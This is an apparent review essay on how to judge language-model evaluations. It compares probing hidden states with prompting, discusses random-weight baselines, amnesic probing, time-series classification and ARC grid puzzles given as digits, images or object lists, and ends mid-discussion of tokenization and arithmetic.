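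Across ten tasks, including sentiment and paraphrase detection, InferSent, an encoder trained on a large set of annotated sentence pairs, beat the best random encoder by an average of 1.7 points. SkipThought, which had taken about a month to train, averaged 0.4 points below that random encoder, though it used older word vectors. Training mattered more when the task depended on word order. A classifier detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped scored 69.4% with SkipThought's vectors, 62.9% with the echo state network's and 49.8%, about chance level, with the random matrix's.

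A larger vector can also raise the score, and the gain can be mistaken for knowledge. Averaging 300-number word vectors gave 81.5% on classifying questions by type. Multiplying them by a random matrix to get 4,096 numbers raised that to 88.8%, more than SkipThought's 88.4%. Wieting and Kiela therefore recommend comparing a trained encoder with a random baseline of the same size, or with the same encoder given random weights. The same control applies to any probed model, including one that classifies time series. The experimenter still has to decide which parts to randomise. These random encoders kept their trained word vectors, so the 1.7 points measure only what training the sentence encoder added, and most of the language learning had happened before that.

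### Removing a property to see whether the model uses it

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a model uses a property that a probe can decode. They removed the property from BERT's hidden states and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words.

They trained a linear probe for the property, found the directions in the hidden states that it relied on, and deleted them. For a single direction $w$, the new hidden state is

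$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

which leaves nothing along $w$ for that probe to use. They then trained another probe on what remained, deleted its directions too, and continued until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicted words from the altered states. Because deleting anything may do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions as a control.

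With the target word hidden from BERT, it normally predicted about 57% of words correctly. All figures are percentages:

| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 31.8 | 84.4 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 13.2 | 78.3 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Grammatical relation | 11.4 | 71.2 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
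| Named entity type | 86.1 | 90.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.5 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 58.5 | 83.2 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The part-of-speech result is convincing. Removing information about the 12 classes lowered BERT's accuracy by about 24 points, compared with 2 for removing random directions. The errors also fit a loss of part-of-speech information. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%, and in some sentences "and" became "rotate" and "of" became "say". Phrase boundaries were just as easy to decode, but removing them made almost no difference, and it helped slightly when BERT could see the target word. In that setting, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe decoded a property and how much removing that property reduced accuracy, though six properties are too few to rule one out.

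They also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is weaker. Removing these relations meant deleting so many directions that it wiped out the hidden states, and deleting random directions as a control did exactly as much damage. With the target word visible, removing the relations cut accuracy from 94% to 7%, but random deletion alone cut it to 12%.

Accuracy can also drop because the method removed something correlated with the property. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by restoring the true labels and retraining the output layer. For the 12 parts of speech, accuracy recovered to 66%. This is above the original 57% because the true tag of a hidden word is a strong hint, which makes the check rather lenient. A lack of any drop is also ambiguous. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and BERT may have used the property in an earlier layer,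 since deleting phrase boundaries from its middle layers did reduce accuracy. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) extends the method by changing the encoded information instead of deleting it, so the experimenter can test whether the model's answers change in a particular way, as well as whether they get worse.

### Probes that outscore the model's own answers

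Recent studies compare a probe's results with the same model's answers when prompted. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) did this for requests a user might make of an AI agent. They labelled each request by whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world. "Can you set a new alarm for me at 17:15?" is labelled no, no and yes.

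Choo and colleagues trained linear probes on 1,600 labelled requests, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote anything. On 920 test requests, the probes got all three labels right 92.5% to 94.8% of the time for four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When given the definitions and four solved examples, the same models got all three right only 54% to 69% of the time. Choo and colleagues describe the information as accessible in the hidden states but not reliably expressed.

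But the probe learned from 1,600 examples, while the model was given four. Some of the labels follow conventions that are hard to guess, such as the rule that "find a hotel" changes nothing even if the user means to book one. Choo and colleagues also trained ordinary text classifiers on the same 1,600 requests, without using the probed models, and these scored 83% to 86%. Even a classifier that counts words beat every model's own answers, so a higher score than the model's answers doesn't show that the model has unexpressed knowledge. Much of the gap between the probes and the models' answers probably comes from the extra training examples. Better evidence that the hidden states contain the information comes from 220 requests with misleading wording, where the probes scored 58% to 62% and the text classifiers 36% to 39%. Choo and colleagues acknowledge that none of this tests whether a model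 uses the information when it picks a tool.

Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025) also found this gap in larger models. In *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, they tested five models with 3 to 120 billion weights on features of optimisation problems. Probes recovered more about these features than direct questions did, and the gap narrowed as models got larger but didn't close.

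In *Decodable but Not Actionable*, Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026) used more controls and also trained the model itself. They converted engineering sketches into text that listed each line, circle or point with its coordinates, but left out the stated relations between them. The task was to name the relation between two shapes from eight options, such as parallel, tangent or none. They measured performance with macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each class and averages the results over the classes. Guessing gives 0.125.

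Linear probes on eight models scored 0.678 to 0.720. Their selectivity, the drop in score when the same probes were trained on shuffled labels, was at least 0.558. Probes on random-weight copies of the models still reached 0.475 to 0.546, so pretraining added about 0.2. On the raw coordinates, a linear classifier scored 0.372 and boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, scored 0.697. This illustrates Pimentel and colleagues' point, since the relation was already in the input and the models made it easier to extract.

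The random-weight control mattered even more on a second task, judging whether a whole sketch had too few constraints, too many or the right number. Probes scored 0.718 to 0.739 on the pretrained models and 0.676 to 0.690 on models with random weights. Pretraining barely improved the scores, but without the control a reader would have credited it with the skill.

Liang and colleagues asked the models to name the relation between two shapes, without giving them any solved examples. The models scored between 0.028 and 0.344 on pairs where the probes scored about 0.7. Mistral-7B answered "Coincident" 99.8% of the time. Correcting for each model's preferred answers raised the scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380.

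They then intervened in three of the models. Adding noise to one shape's input sometimes changed the probe's prediction, and putting back the clean hidden state at layer 4 restored the original prediction in 75% to 84% of those cases. This shows that the probe depends on those states, but not that the model's answers do. To test whether the answers do, they shifted the hidden states from "no constraint" towards "parallel", along the average difference between the two classes. The strongest shift produced the intended answer at most 7% of the time, no more reliably than shifts in random directions.

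Finally, they fine-tuned the three models with low-rank adapters on 400 labelled pairs, and trained new probes on the same 400 pairs with the models frozen:

| Model | Asked directly | Fine-tuned on 400 pairs | Probe trained on 400 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.089 | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.680 | 0.627 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.129 | 0.699 | 0.624 |

With equal training data, the models' own answers were slightly better than the probes'. Boosted trees trained on 400 pairs reached at most 0.484, so starting from a pretrained model helped. Fine-tuning may have taught the models to output a relation that their hidden states already encoded, or it may have changed the hidden states. Liang and colleagues leave this open and suggest comparing the hidden states before and after fine-tuning.

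## Time-series classification, prompted and probed

Tan and colleagues' ablations measured what a language model adds to a forecaster built around it. *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification* (Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) left the language model intact and compared prompting it with probing it. Classification means giving one label to a whole recording, such as "walking" for a short stretch of motion data from a phone. When prompted, three models did no better than guessing. Probes on the same models did far better, and Schumacher and colleagues conclude that the models' apparent weakness comes from prompting. But probing an untrained network gives most of the same improvement over prompting.

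They set out to avoid three confounds in earlier work. Scores can depend on prompt engineering, fine-tuning for the task changes the model under test, and learned add-ons may solve the task themselves. *Enhancing LLM Reasoning for Time Series Classification by Tailored Thinking* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes ReasonTSC, a system that illustrates how large the add-on problem can be. GPT-4o-mini averaged 33.3% accuracy on 15 datasets when it reasoned step by step from the numbers, and 65.8% inside ReasonTSC. But ReasonTSC also gives the language model the prediction and confidence scores of MOMENT, a time-series model trained on the whole training set. MOMENT alone averaged 64.4%. GPT-4o-mini changed only 2.8% of MOMENT's answers and added 1.4 points, far less than the 32-point gain suggests. DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, changed 9.4% of the answers and added 4.7 points.

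### One prompt, two readings

Schumacher and colleagues used six datasets that vary a lot in size:

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Time steps | Training items | Test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | Desktop or laptop, from a day's electricity use | 2 | 720 | 250 | 250 |
| EMG | Healthy muscle or one of two disorders | 3 | 1,500 | 267 | 47 |
| HAD | Daily activities, from motion sensors | 12 | 128 | 34,779 | 7,929 |
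| HAR | Daily activities, from a phone | 6 | 206 | 7,352 | 2,947 |
| RWC | Right whale call or ocean noise | 2 | 4,000 | 25,499 | 4,501 |
| TEE | Type of lightning event, from a satellite | 7 | 319 | 70 | 73 |

Each recording reached the model as digits, as a plot, or as both. For the digits, they wrote every value to two decimal places, dropped the decimal point, put spaces between digits and put commas between time steps. The series 1.0, 20, 0.33 becomes

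`1 0 0 , 2 0 0 0 , 0 3 3`

The spaces give every digit its own token. Without them, a tokenizer might keep 2000 whole but split 2033 in two, so the model would receive similar numbers in dissimilar forms. The plots were line charts with titles and axis labels, except those of the whale recordings, which were spectrograms (plots of each frequency's strength over time).

The rest of the prompt contained a description of the task, the options listed by letter, and an instruction to answer in a set format without explaining the reasoning. It also included hints, for example that laptops tend to use less power than desktops. Schumacher and colleagues adapted these hints from *A Picture is Worth A Thousand Numbers* (Liu, Liu and Prakash, 2024).

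For the prompted score, the model wrote an answer. For the probed score, the same frozen model processed the same prompt, and the researchers recorded the hidden state of the last token at every layer. They then trained a separate logistic regression, which is a linear classifier, on each layer's hidden states for the training items. The main tests used three models that accept images: Llama 3.2 Vision with 11 billion weights, Mistral Small 3.1 with 24 billion, and Qwen2.5-VL with 32 billion. With digits and plot together, the average macro F1 scores were:

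| Model | Prompted | Probed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.150 | 0.611 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.649 |
| Qwen | 0.242 | 0.672 |

The probe scored higher on every dataset with every model. Schumacher and colleagues add that the probes often match or exceed specialised time-series models. That claim is generous, because three dedicated time-series encoders averaged 0.758 to 0.791. Mistral's and Qwen's probes beat OneFitsAll, the GPT-2 system that Tan and colleagues ablated, which averaged 0.615. But OneFitsAll scored only 0.296 on EMG, where almost everything else was close to perfect. Without EMG, OneFitsAll averages 0.684 and the best probe averages 0.607.

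### The prompted models mostly repeated themselves

Picking an option at random would average about 0.27 on these datasets, so the prompted models scored slightly below chance. A model that merely lacked the ability would score near chance, and the whale results suggest why these models scored lower. With both inputs, Llama and Mistral each scored 0.190 on the whale recordings, and Qwen scored 0.222. Always giving the more common answer would score 0.434, and always giving the rarer one about 0.190. So Llama and Mistral almost certainly gave the rarer answer nearly every time, and Qwen probably gave it most of the time.

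The results of repeated sampling fit this explanation. Schumacher and colleagues ran the same prompt twenty times per item and computed pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Pass@k rose only from 0.291 for one answer to 0.340 for twenty. On the task of choosing between "desktop" and "laptop", pass@20 was at most 0.568, although random guessing would almost always be right at least once in twenty tries. The errors are therefore mostly systematic, although a low sampling temperature, which makes a model's outputs more alike, would also limit the gain from repeated sampling.

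To test sensitivity to wording, they had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the prompts ten ways without changing the meaning. The difference between the best and worst wording averaged 0.088 across five datasets and three forms of input, and ranged from 0 to 0.236. That is large compared with the average score of 0.170, but small compared with the gap between prompting and probing. Even picking the best wording separately for each dataset and input gives an average of only 0.223.

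Nor did the usual ways of improving a prompt help much. On a smaller sample of five datasets, with at most 100 test items each, they tried adding two solved examples per class and asking the model to reason in writing:

| Model | Plain prompt | Two examples per class | Written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.174 | 0.163 | 0.220 |
| Mistral | 0.340 | 0.321 | 0.296 |
| Qwen | 0.290 | 0.280 | 0.289 |

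Asking for written reasoning changed the probes' scores by about 0.01 in either direction. Schumacher and colleagues take these results as a reason to treat the plain prompt as representative. However, the table averages over inputs given as digits, as plots and as both, so a gain from examples in plot form could cancel out a loss from examples in digit form.

### Subtracting the random-weight baseline

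As a control, Schumacher and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Llama with random weights. With both inputs, this probe averaged 0.583. They present this score as a baseline that all three pretrained models exceed, but they do not subtract it from the headline result.

Write $A(M)$ for a model's prompted score, $P(M)$ for its probed score, and $M_0$ for the random-weight network. Then

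$$P(M) - A(M) = \big[P(M) - P(M_0)\big] + \big[P(M_0) - A(M)\big].$$

The left side is the reported gap. The first bracket is what the pretrained model adds to the probe's score, and the second is how far the score of a probe on an untrained network exceeds the prompted score.

| Model | Reported gap | Added over random weights | Reached with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.461 | 0.028 | 0.433 |
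| Mistral | 0.388 | 0.066 | 0.322 |
| Qwen | 0.430 | 0.089 | 0.341 |

By this accounting, pretraining explains 6% of Llama's gap, 17% of Mistral's and 21% of Qwen's. Only Llama's figure comes from comparing two networks of the same design. Mistral and Qwen are larger and built differently, and nobody knows what random copies of them would have scored. Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge using only one random network but argue that the gap between probing and prompting is too large and consistent to depend on it. That argument doesn't extend to how much of the gap comes from pretraining, because the differences there are under 0.1.

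Llama's score of 0.611 is poor evidence of anything Llama learned, because an untrained network scores 0.583. The subtraction doesn't show that this 0.583 has nothing to do with Llama, however. The trained and untrained networks may preserve the same easy cues, which a probe would then find in both.

An untrained network can do this well because its attention layers still mix the input into the last token's hidden state. The mixing is random but fixed, so similar recordings tend to produce similar vectors, and a linear classifier with enough labels can separate the classes. The random sentence encoders in Wieting and Kiela's experiments worked the same way. A regression on the raw digits scored 0.411, so passing the data through random weights added 0.172. That is about twice what pretraining added for Qwen and six times what it added for Llama.

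The layer-by-layer results also need to be compared with the random network's. Llama's probes approached their best scores by about layer 5 with both inputs and layer 10 with digits alone. Qwen's did so by layer 1 or 2, and Mistral's by about layer 12, or layer 20 with plots alone. Schumacher and colleagues read this as a sign that the models act as general sequence encoders before any higher-level reasoning begins. But the random network reached its usual score at layer 1, so reaching a score early doesn't show that pretraining produced it. Llama's scores stay close to the random network's across the layers with digits alone, but are higher from about layer 5 onward with both inputs.

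The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Random weights | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU | 0.573 | 0.640 | 0.684 | 0.676 |
| EMG | 0.933 | 1.000 | 0.933 | 1.000 |
| HAD | 0.369 | 0.406 | 0.438 | 0.374 |
| HAR | 0.592 | 0.723 | 0.730 | 0.737 |
| RWC | 0.597 | 0.672 | 0.645 | 0.656 |
| TEE | 0.436 | 0.223 | 0.462 | 0.592 |

On EMG, Llama scored 0.175 when prompted and 1.000 when probed, the most striking contrast in the original paper. This contrast is also the least informative, because a randomly initialized copy of Llama scored 0.933. On TEE, Llama scored far below the random copy, though this may be partly noise because there were only 70 training items and 73 test items. Excluding TEE raises Llama's average advantage over the random copy from 0.028 to 0.075.

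HAR gives the best evidence that pretraining contributed something, with all three models beating the random network by 0.131 to 0.145 on nearly 3,000 test items. The advantage is smaller on the whale recordings, 0.048 to 0.075, on an even larger test set. These differences are too big to be sampling noise, but they are modest. Zheng and colleagues, who tested both classification and forecasting, likewise found that language models had minimal advantages over simpler baselines, including randomly initialised language models.

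### Digits against plots

Giving a model the same recording in two forms, with the same question, shows how much the form of the input matters. These are the average probe scores for each form. Several averages printed in the paper's comparison of inputs do not match the dataset scores beside them, so the columns for digits and plots use averages recalculated from those scores:

| Probed network | Digits | Plot | Both |
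|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.563 | 0.687 | 0.611 |
| Mistral | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.649 |
| Qwen | 0.633 | 0.621 | 0.672 |
| Random-weight Llama | 0.572 | 0.172 | 0.583 |

With digits alone, Llama does no better than its untrained copy, and its printed average of 0.547 is further behind. Mistral is about level with the random network, slightly below it here and slightly above it on the printed average, at 0.579. Schumacher and colleagues also probed two models that take only text. Google's Gemma 2 averaged 0.596, just above the random network, and OpenAI's GPT-oss averaged 0.466, well below it. Of the five pretrained models, only Qwen has a clear lead when the input is digits.

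With plots alone, the result seems to reverse. Llama gets its best score, 0.687, and the random network drops to 0.172. Schumacher and colleagues cite this larger difference as further support for their conclusion. But the 0.172 is suspicious, because on each of the six datasets the random network's score matches, to three decimal places, the score for always choosing the most common class. (The printed average for that baseline is 0.195, but its six scores also average 0.172.) A probe would produce these scores if the network's hidden state were the same for every plot.

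The design of Llama 3.2 Vision offers a likely cause. Image information enters the language model through extra layers, each with gates that control how much gets in. In simplified form, an extra layer computes

$$h' = h + \tanh(g)\, c,$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $c$ is the contribution from the image, and $g$ is the gate, a single trained number. In the code for this design in vLLM, a program for running language models, the gates have a starting value of zero. Since $\tanh(0) = 0$, a network that still has its starting values ignores the image completely. Pretraining opens the gates. Schumacher and colleagues do not describe how they initialised their random copy, so this is an inference, but it accounts for the exact match on all six datasets.

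If it is right, the control with plots alone is uninformative. It shows only that a network cannot classify pictures it does not receive, and does not measure what random weights could do with a picture. In the comparison with both inputs, the random network would have had only the digits, which fits how little its score changed when the plot was added, from 0.572 to 0.583. Llama's lead of 0.028 would then be that of a model with digits and a plot over a network with digits alone.

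A better control would open the gates, or keep the trained image encoder and randomise only the language model. The second option matters because the encoder may account for most of the score. *TiViT* reports state-of-the-art time-series classification from the hidden states of frozen image models, without a language model. Probing the encoder's output before it reaches Llama would show how much of the 0.687 can be achieved with the encoder alone.

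Plots helped the prompted models less than the averages suggest. Mistral's average rose from 0.270 with digits to 0.358 with plots, and Qwen's from 0.257 to 0.292, but EMG accounts for most of Mistral's gain and all of Qwen's. Larger models have shown a much clearer benefit. *Plots Unlock Time-Series Understanding in Multimodal Models* (Daswani, Bellaiche and colleagues, 2024) gave the same data as text or as plots to two GPT-4o models and two Gemini 1.5 models. To make the comparison fair, it used the best of several text formats for the numbers. Plots did better in 38 of 42 comparisons. GPT-4o did worse with plots when it had to match a quadratic curve to its derivative without examples, a task that depends on exact magnitudes as well as shape.

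Daswani and colleagues also varied the number of solved examples. On detecting falls from motion data, GPT-4o's F1 was 0.32 higher with plots than with text when it was given one example, and 0.50 higher with ten. The gap grew with more examples for all four models, both on detecting falls and on recognising activities. The length of the text examples is probably a large part of the reason. Liu and colleagues, who used five of the six datasets in Schumacher and colleagues' study, found that one whale recording written as digits takes up to 60,000 tokens. A model with room for 128,000 tokens can fit only one such example beside the test item, which is too few to show both of the task's classes. In their tests, adding examples as digits often lowered accuracy.

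### Thousands of labels for the probe, none for the prompt

Another difference is that the probe learned from 34,779 labelled recordings on HAD, while the prompted model got none. These labels supply information that general knowledge can't. The hints for HAR list features to consider, such as the signal's mean, range and spectral entropy, but not which values go with walking upstairs and which with walking downstairs. Those values depend on the sensor, its position on the body and the units. Even an expert on walking would struggle to name the activity from three columns of numbers, but would improve quickly after seeing some labelled examples.

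In the random-weight control, labels plus an untrained network are enough to close most of the gap between the prompted and probed scores. Schumacher and colleagues argue that this control rules out supervised training as the source of the gap, but it shows only that supervised training doesn't account for all of the probes' scores.

A fair comparison would give both methods the same labels. The test with two examples per class does this only partly, because its probes still trained on up to 500 recordings. Researchers could either train the probes on the same two examples per class or fine-tune the models on the full training sets and score their written answers. When Liang, Cheng and Wajid fine-tuned models on engineering sketches, 400 labelled pairs were enough for the models' written answers to overtake the probes.

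Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge some of these limits. They don't claim that the models use the information the probes find, and they warn against treating a high probe score as evidence of temporal reasoning. The probes may be relying on simple cues such as the signal's range, trend or periodicity. They argue that these benchmarks require exactly such cues, so the failure to use them when prompted is still a fault of prompting as an evaluation method. That argument would be more convincing if the cues were something a model had learned to extract, but a random network preserves them too.

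Near-chance accuracy on a plain prompt is still no evidence that a model's hidden states lack the information needed to classify a recording. This is a weak conclusion, since almost any network given the digits will retain much of that information. HAR and the whale recordings give some support to the stronger claim in the paper's title, that prompting underestimates what the models can do, but far less than a rise from 0.150 to 0.611 implies.

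Liu and colleagues have better evidence for it, because they changed the prompt and scored the models' own answers. When the prompt gave the series as digits, with no examples, GPT-4o and three other large models performed close to chance. On the four tasks that experts had labelled, including EMG, TEE and the whale calls, models that accept images beat all eight supervised time-series models when the prompt contained plots, written guidance and only a few labelled examples per class.

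## Grid puzzles given as text, images and objects

Digits and a picture can both record every cell of a coloured grid exactly, so they can give a model the same data, whereas a plot of a time series loses precision that the digits keep. The best-known grid puzzles come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of input and output grids, then one more input. The solver has to infer the rule that turns inputs into outputs and apply it to the last input. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

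Chollet designed ARC to test reasoning about unfamiliar problems that require only basic notions such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes ARC-AGI-2, which keeps the format but has harder puzzles. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover.

### One grid in three forms

Suppose the rule is that a red line moves up until it touches a blue one. Here is one input as rows of digits, where 0 is black, 1 is blue and 2 is red:

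```
1 1 1 1 1
0 0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
0 2 0 0 0
0 2 0 0 0
```

As an image:

```
🟦🟦🟦🟦🟦
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛⬛⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟥⬛⬛⬛
⬛🟥⬛⬛⬛
```

As a list of objects:

```
blue line: row 1, columns 1 to 5
red line: column 2, rows 4 to 5
```

A language model receives the digits as one long sequence. The blue cells are next to each other in this sequence, but the two red cells are five numbers apart, and would be 30 apart in a grid with 30 columns, so the model has to work out that they touch in the grid. But digits give the exact colour of every cell, and the model can copy them.

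The image shows at a glance that the red cells form a line, but exact positions are harder to read. *Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) reports that models often confuse a cell with its neighbours in a picture of a 20 × 20 grid. With the object list, solving the puzzle means changing "rows 4 to 5" to "rows 2 to 3". But to make that list, somebody had to decide that the red cells belong together and the black ones are background.

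### Object lists for GPT-4

Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, tested GPT-4 on 50 easy ARC puzzles. With plain text, GPT-4 did best when each cell's colour was written as a word, solving 13 puzzles. It solved 23 when they used ARGA, an earlier puzzle-solving program that uses no machine learning, to convert each grid into a list of objects. On ARC's full set of 400 training puzzles, the count rose from 81 to 97, and on Mini-ARC, a set with 5 × 5 grids, it rose from 35 to 45 out of 149. GPT-4 gave correct explanations for 3 of the 13 puzzles it solved from plain text and for 20 of the 23 it solved from objects.

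The best evidence that plain text was an obstacle comes from rotating puzzles by 90 degrees. Rotation leaves the rule essentially the same but turns horizontal objects, whose cells are adjacent in the text, into vertical ones, whose cells are scattered. GPT-4 solved this many out of 50:

| Type of puzzle | Text, horizontal | Text, vertical | Objects, horizontal | Objects, vertical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
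| Fill | 46 | 1 | 48 | 49 |
| Move | 12 | 0 | 21 | 20 |
| Pile | 32 | 0 | 42 | 37 |

GPT-4 could clearly find and apply the "fill" rule, yet an evaluator who tested only vertical puzzles would have concluded that it couldn't.

Adding the relations between objects to the best object format reduced the number of puzzles solved from 23 to 16. The result was worst with images, where an early version of GPT-4 that accepted them solved 2 of the 50 puzzles.

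### Errors of perception and errors of reasoning

A model that fails a puzzle given as a picture may have misread the grid or missed the rule. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separates these errors by splitting the task into two stages. First, a model described each image in words without seeing the others, so the description could not contain a rule that depends on comparing them. Then a model received all the images with their descriptions and tried to solve the puzzle.

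The visual puzzles came from Mini-ARC, Bongard-LOGO and ACRE. In Bongard-LOGO, the solver finds a feature that one group of drawings shares and another group lacks. In ACRE, the solver works out which objects make a board light up. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO. On ACRE, the weaker model LLaVA-1.5's rate rose from 22% to 34.5% with its own descriptions and to 82.5% with GPT-4o's. GPT-4o on its own scored 93%, so most of LLaVA's disadvantage on ACRE came from reading the images.

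Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning on 50 to 100 puzzles per set and assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong:

| Puzzles | Images only: perception | Images only: reasoning | With own descriptions: perception | With own descriptions: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | 39 | 5 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO | 32 | 6 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE | 32 | 6 | 25 | 7 |

With images only, perception accounts for 84% to 89% of the errors. Misreading the grid can hide later mistakes the model would have made, so perfect perception wouldn't necessarily fix that share of the failures. On Mini-ARC, the descriptions removed 15 perception errors, but reasoning errors rose by 8, so the model solved only 7 more puzzles.

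Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement entirely to better perception. But the two-stage version also lets the model write more before it answers, which could help by itself. A control in which the model writes equally long text that doesn't describe the image would separate the two effects. Their conclusion about ARC also may not apply to most published ARC scores, which come from puzzles given as text. A model given only text can't misread an image, though it can still fail to recognize the objects in a string of digits, as GPT-4 did.

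Zhang, Zang and colleagues divided ARC puzzles differently, into stating the rule and applying it. To compare ways of finding the rule, they had models read the examples as text or images and always apply the rule in text. To compare ways of applying it, they started from the rule found with images. These are the percentages solved:

| Model | Find rule from text | Find rule from images | Apply rule in text | Apply rule in images |
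|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 | 6.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35.25 | 38.75 | 38.75 | 23.75 |
| o4-mini | 42.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 25.0 |

Images made the models slightly better at finding the rule but much worse at applying it. A rough view of the shapes may be enough to see that something rotates, but applying the rule requires getting every cell right.

### Text and images for newer models

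The gap between text and images was even larger for the reasoning models of 2025. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around concepts such as "inside and outside". Models always had to return the answer as digits. The percentages solved were:

| Model | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
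|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |

People, who saw the puzzles as images, solved 73%, so o3 did better than people or far worse depending on the input format. When given an image, models often got even the grid's size wrong. Python helped o3 partly by letting it use image-processing libraries to read the grid.

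Beger and colleagues asked for the rule as well as the answer, and judged whether the rule captured the concept the puzzle's designers intended. With images and Python, o3 gave an intended rule for 40.0% of puzzles but a correct grid for only 29.2%. With text, however, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. Some unintended rules used the colour codes as numbers. Gemini, for example, sorted shapes by size and broke ties by colour number, although the designers assigned those numbers arbitrarily. Digits therefore give the model an ordering of the colours that a person looking at the picture doesn't have.

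Newer models read rows of digits well. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles of this kind and gave them to open models as bracketed rows. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It did well on concepts that depend on position, such as "center" (83%), and badly on "count" (33%). This suggests that scattered cells are no longer the main obstacle, since they should hurt positional puzzles most, though the concepts may also differ in difficulty for other reasons. The choice of text format still matters somewhat. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine formats and chose comma-separated values. Poor choices lowered performance by about 10%, and lists of coordinates or binary masks, which are hard for models to write, lowered it much more.

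*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports a single trial of Gemini 3.1 Pro on the first level of one ARC-AGI-3 game. When the grid was given as digits, the model used up its budget of 200 to 300 actions without finishing. When it was given as an image, the model finished in 12 to 24 actions, compared with about 10 for people. Banwait concludes that perception, rather than planning, determines results on ARC-AGI-3. A larger test gives this less support, because the full agent scored 59.4% on the public games without a computed description of the scene and 63.5% with one.

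Banwait's agent uses the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and scored 16.53 on the competition's hidden games. Frieder (2026) reports in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* that a system built on the same model, with the same nine-hour limit and type of GPU, reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard. Frieder also compressed the model and trained it further in some versions, and credits many choices together rather than any single component.

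### What ARC Prize allows

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, runs the official tests. Its testing policy for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 is that a model receives the puzzle and returns a grid in a single run, without a harness, code execution or other tools. The model doesn't have to accept images. The Foundation's code runs the test, and the settings for a new model cover its name, reasoning level and token limits, so a developer can't add a program that lists the objects first. The policy aims to give people and machines the same procedure, but people see coloured squares while models usually get digits.

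ARC-AGI-3 began with a similar rule against custom harnesses. The Foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who build software for a particular task. The Decoder reports that in one test, Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

The Foundation now reports ARC-AGI-3 scores under two conditions. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing context, which can, for example, keep the model's hidden reasoning between requests. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already shown how much such settings affect scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard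 harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

Neither harness contains anything about a particular game. When Astra could also write and run code, the Foundation treated the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools. Systems with custom software normally go on a separate Community Leaderboard, although the Foundation may verify exceptional open-source ones. The prize competition also allows such systems, and its winner scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 in December 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

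### Sums with and without commas

Small changes to text can matter as much as switching from digits to images. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 addition problems with numbers of seven to nine digits. The models' tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding 3529456 (352, 945, 6) gives 11831536 (118, 315, 36). The answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its tokens don't line up with theirs. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, makes the tokenizer group digits from the right, which lines the tokens up by place value.

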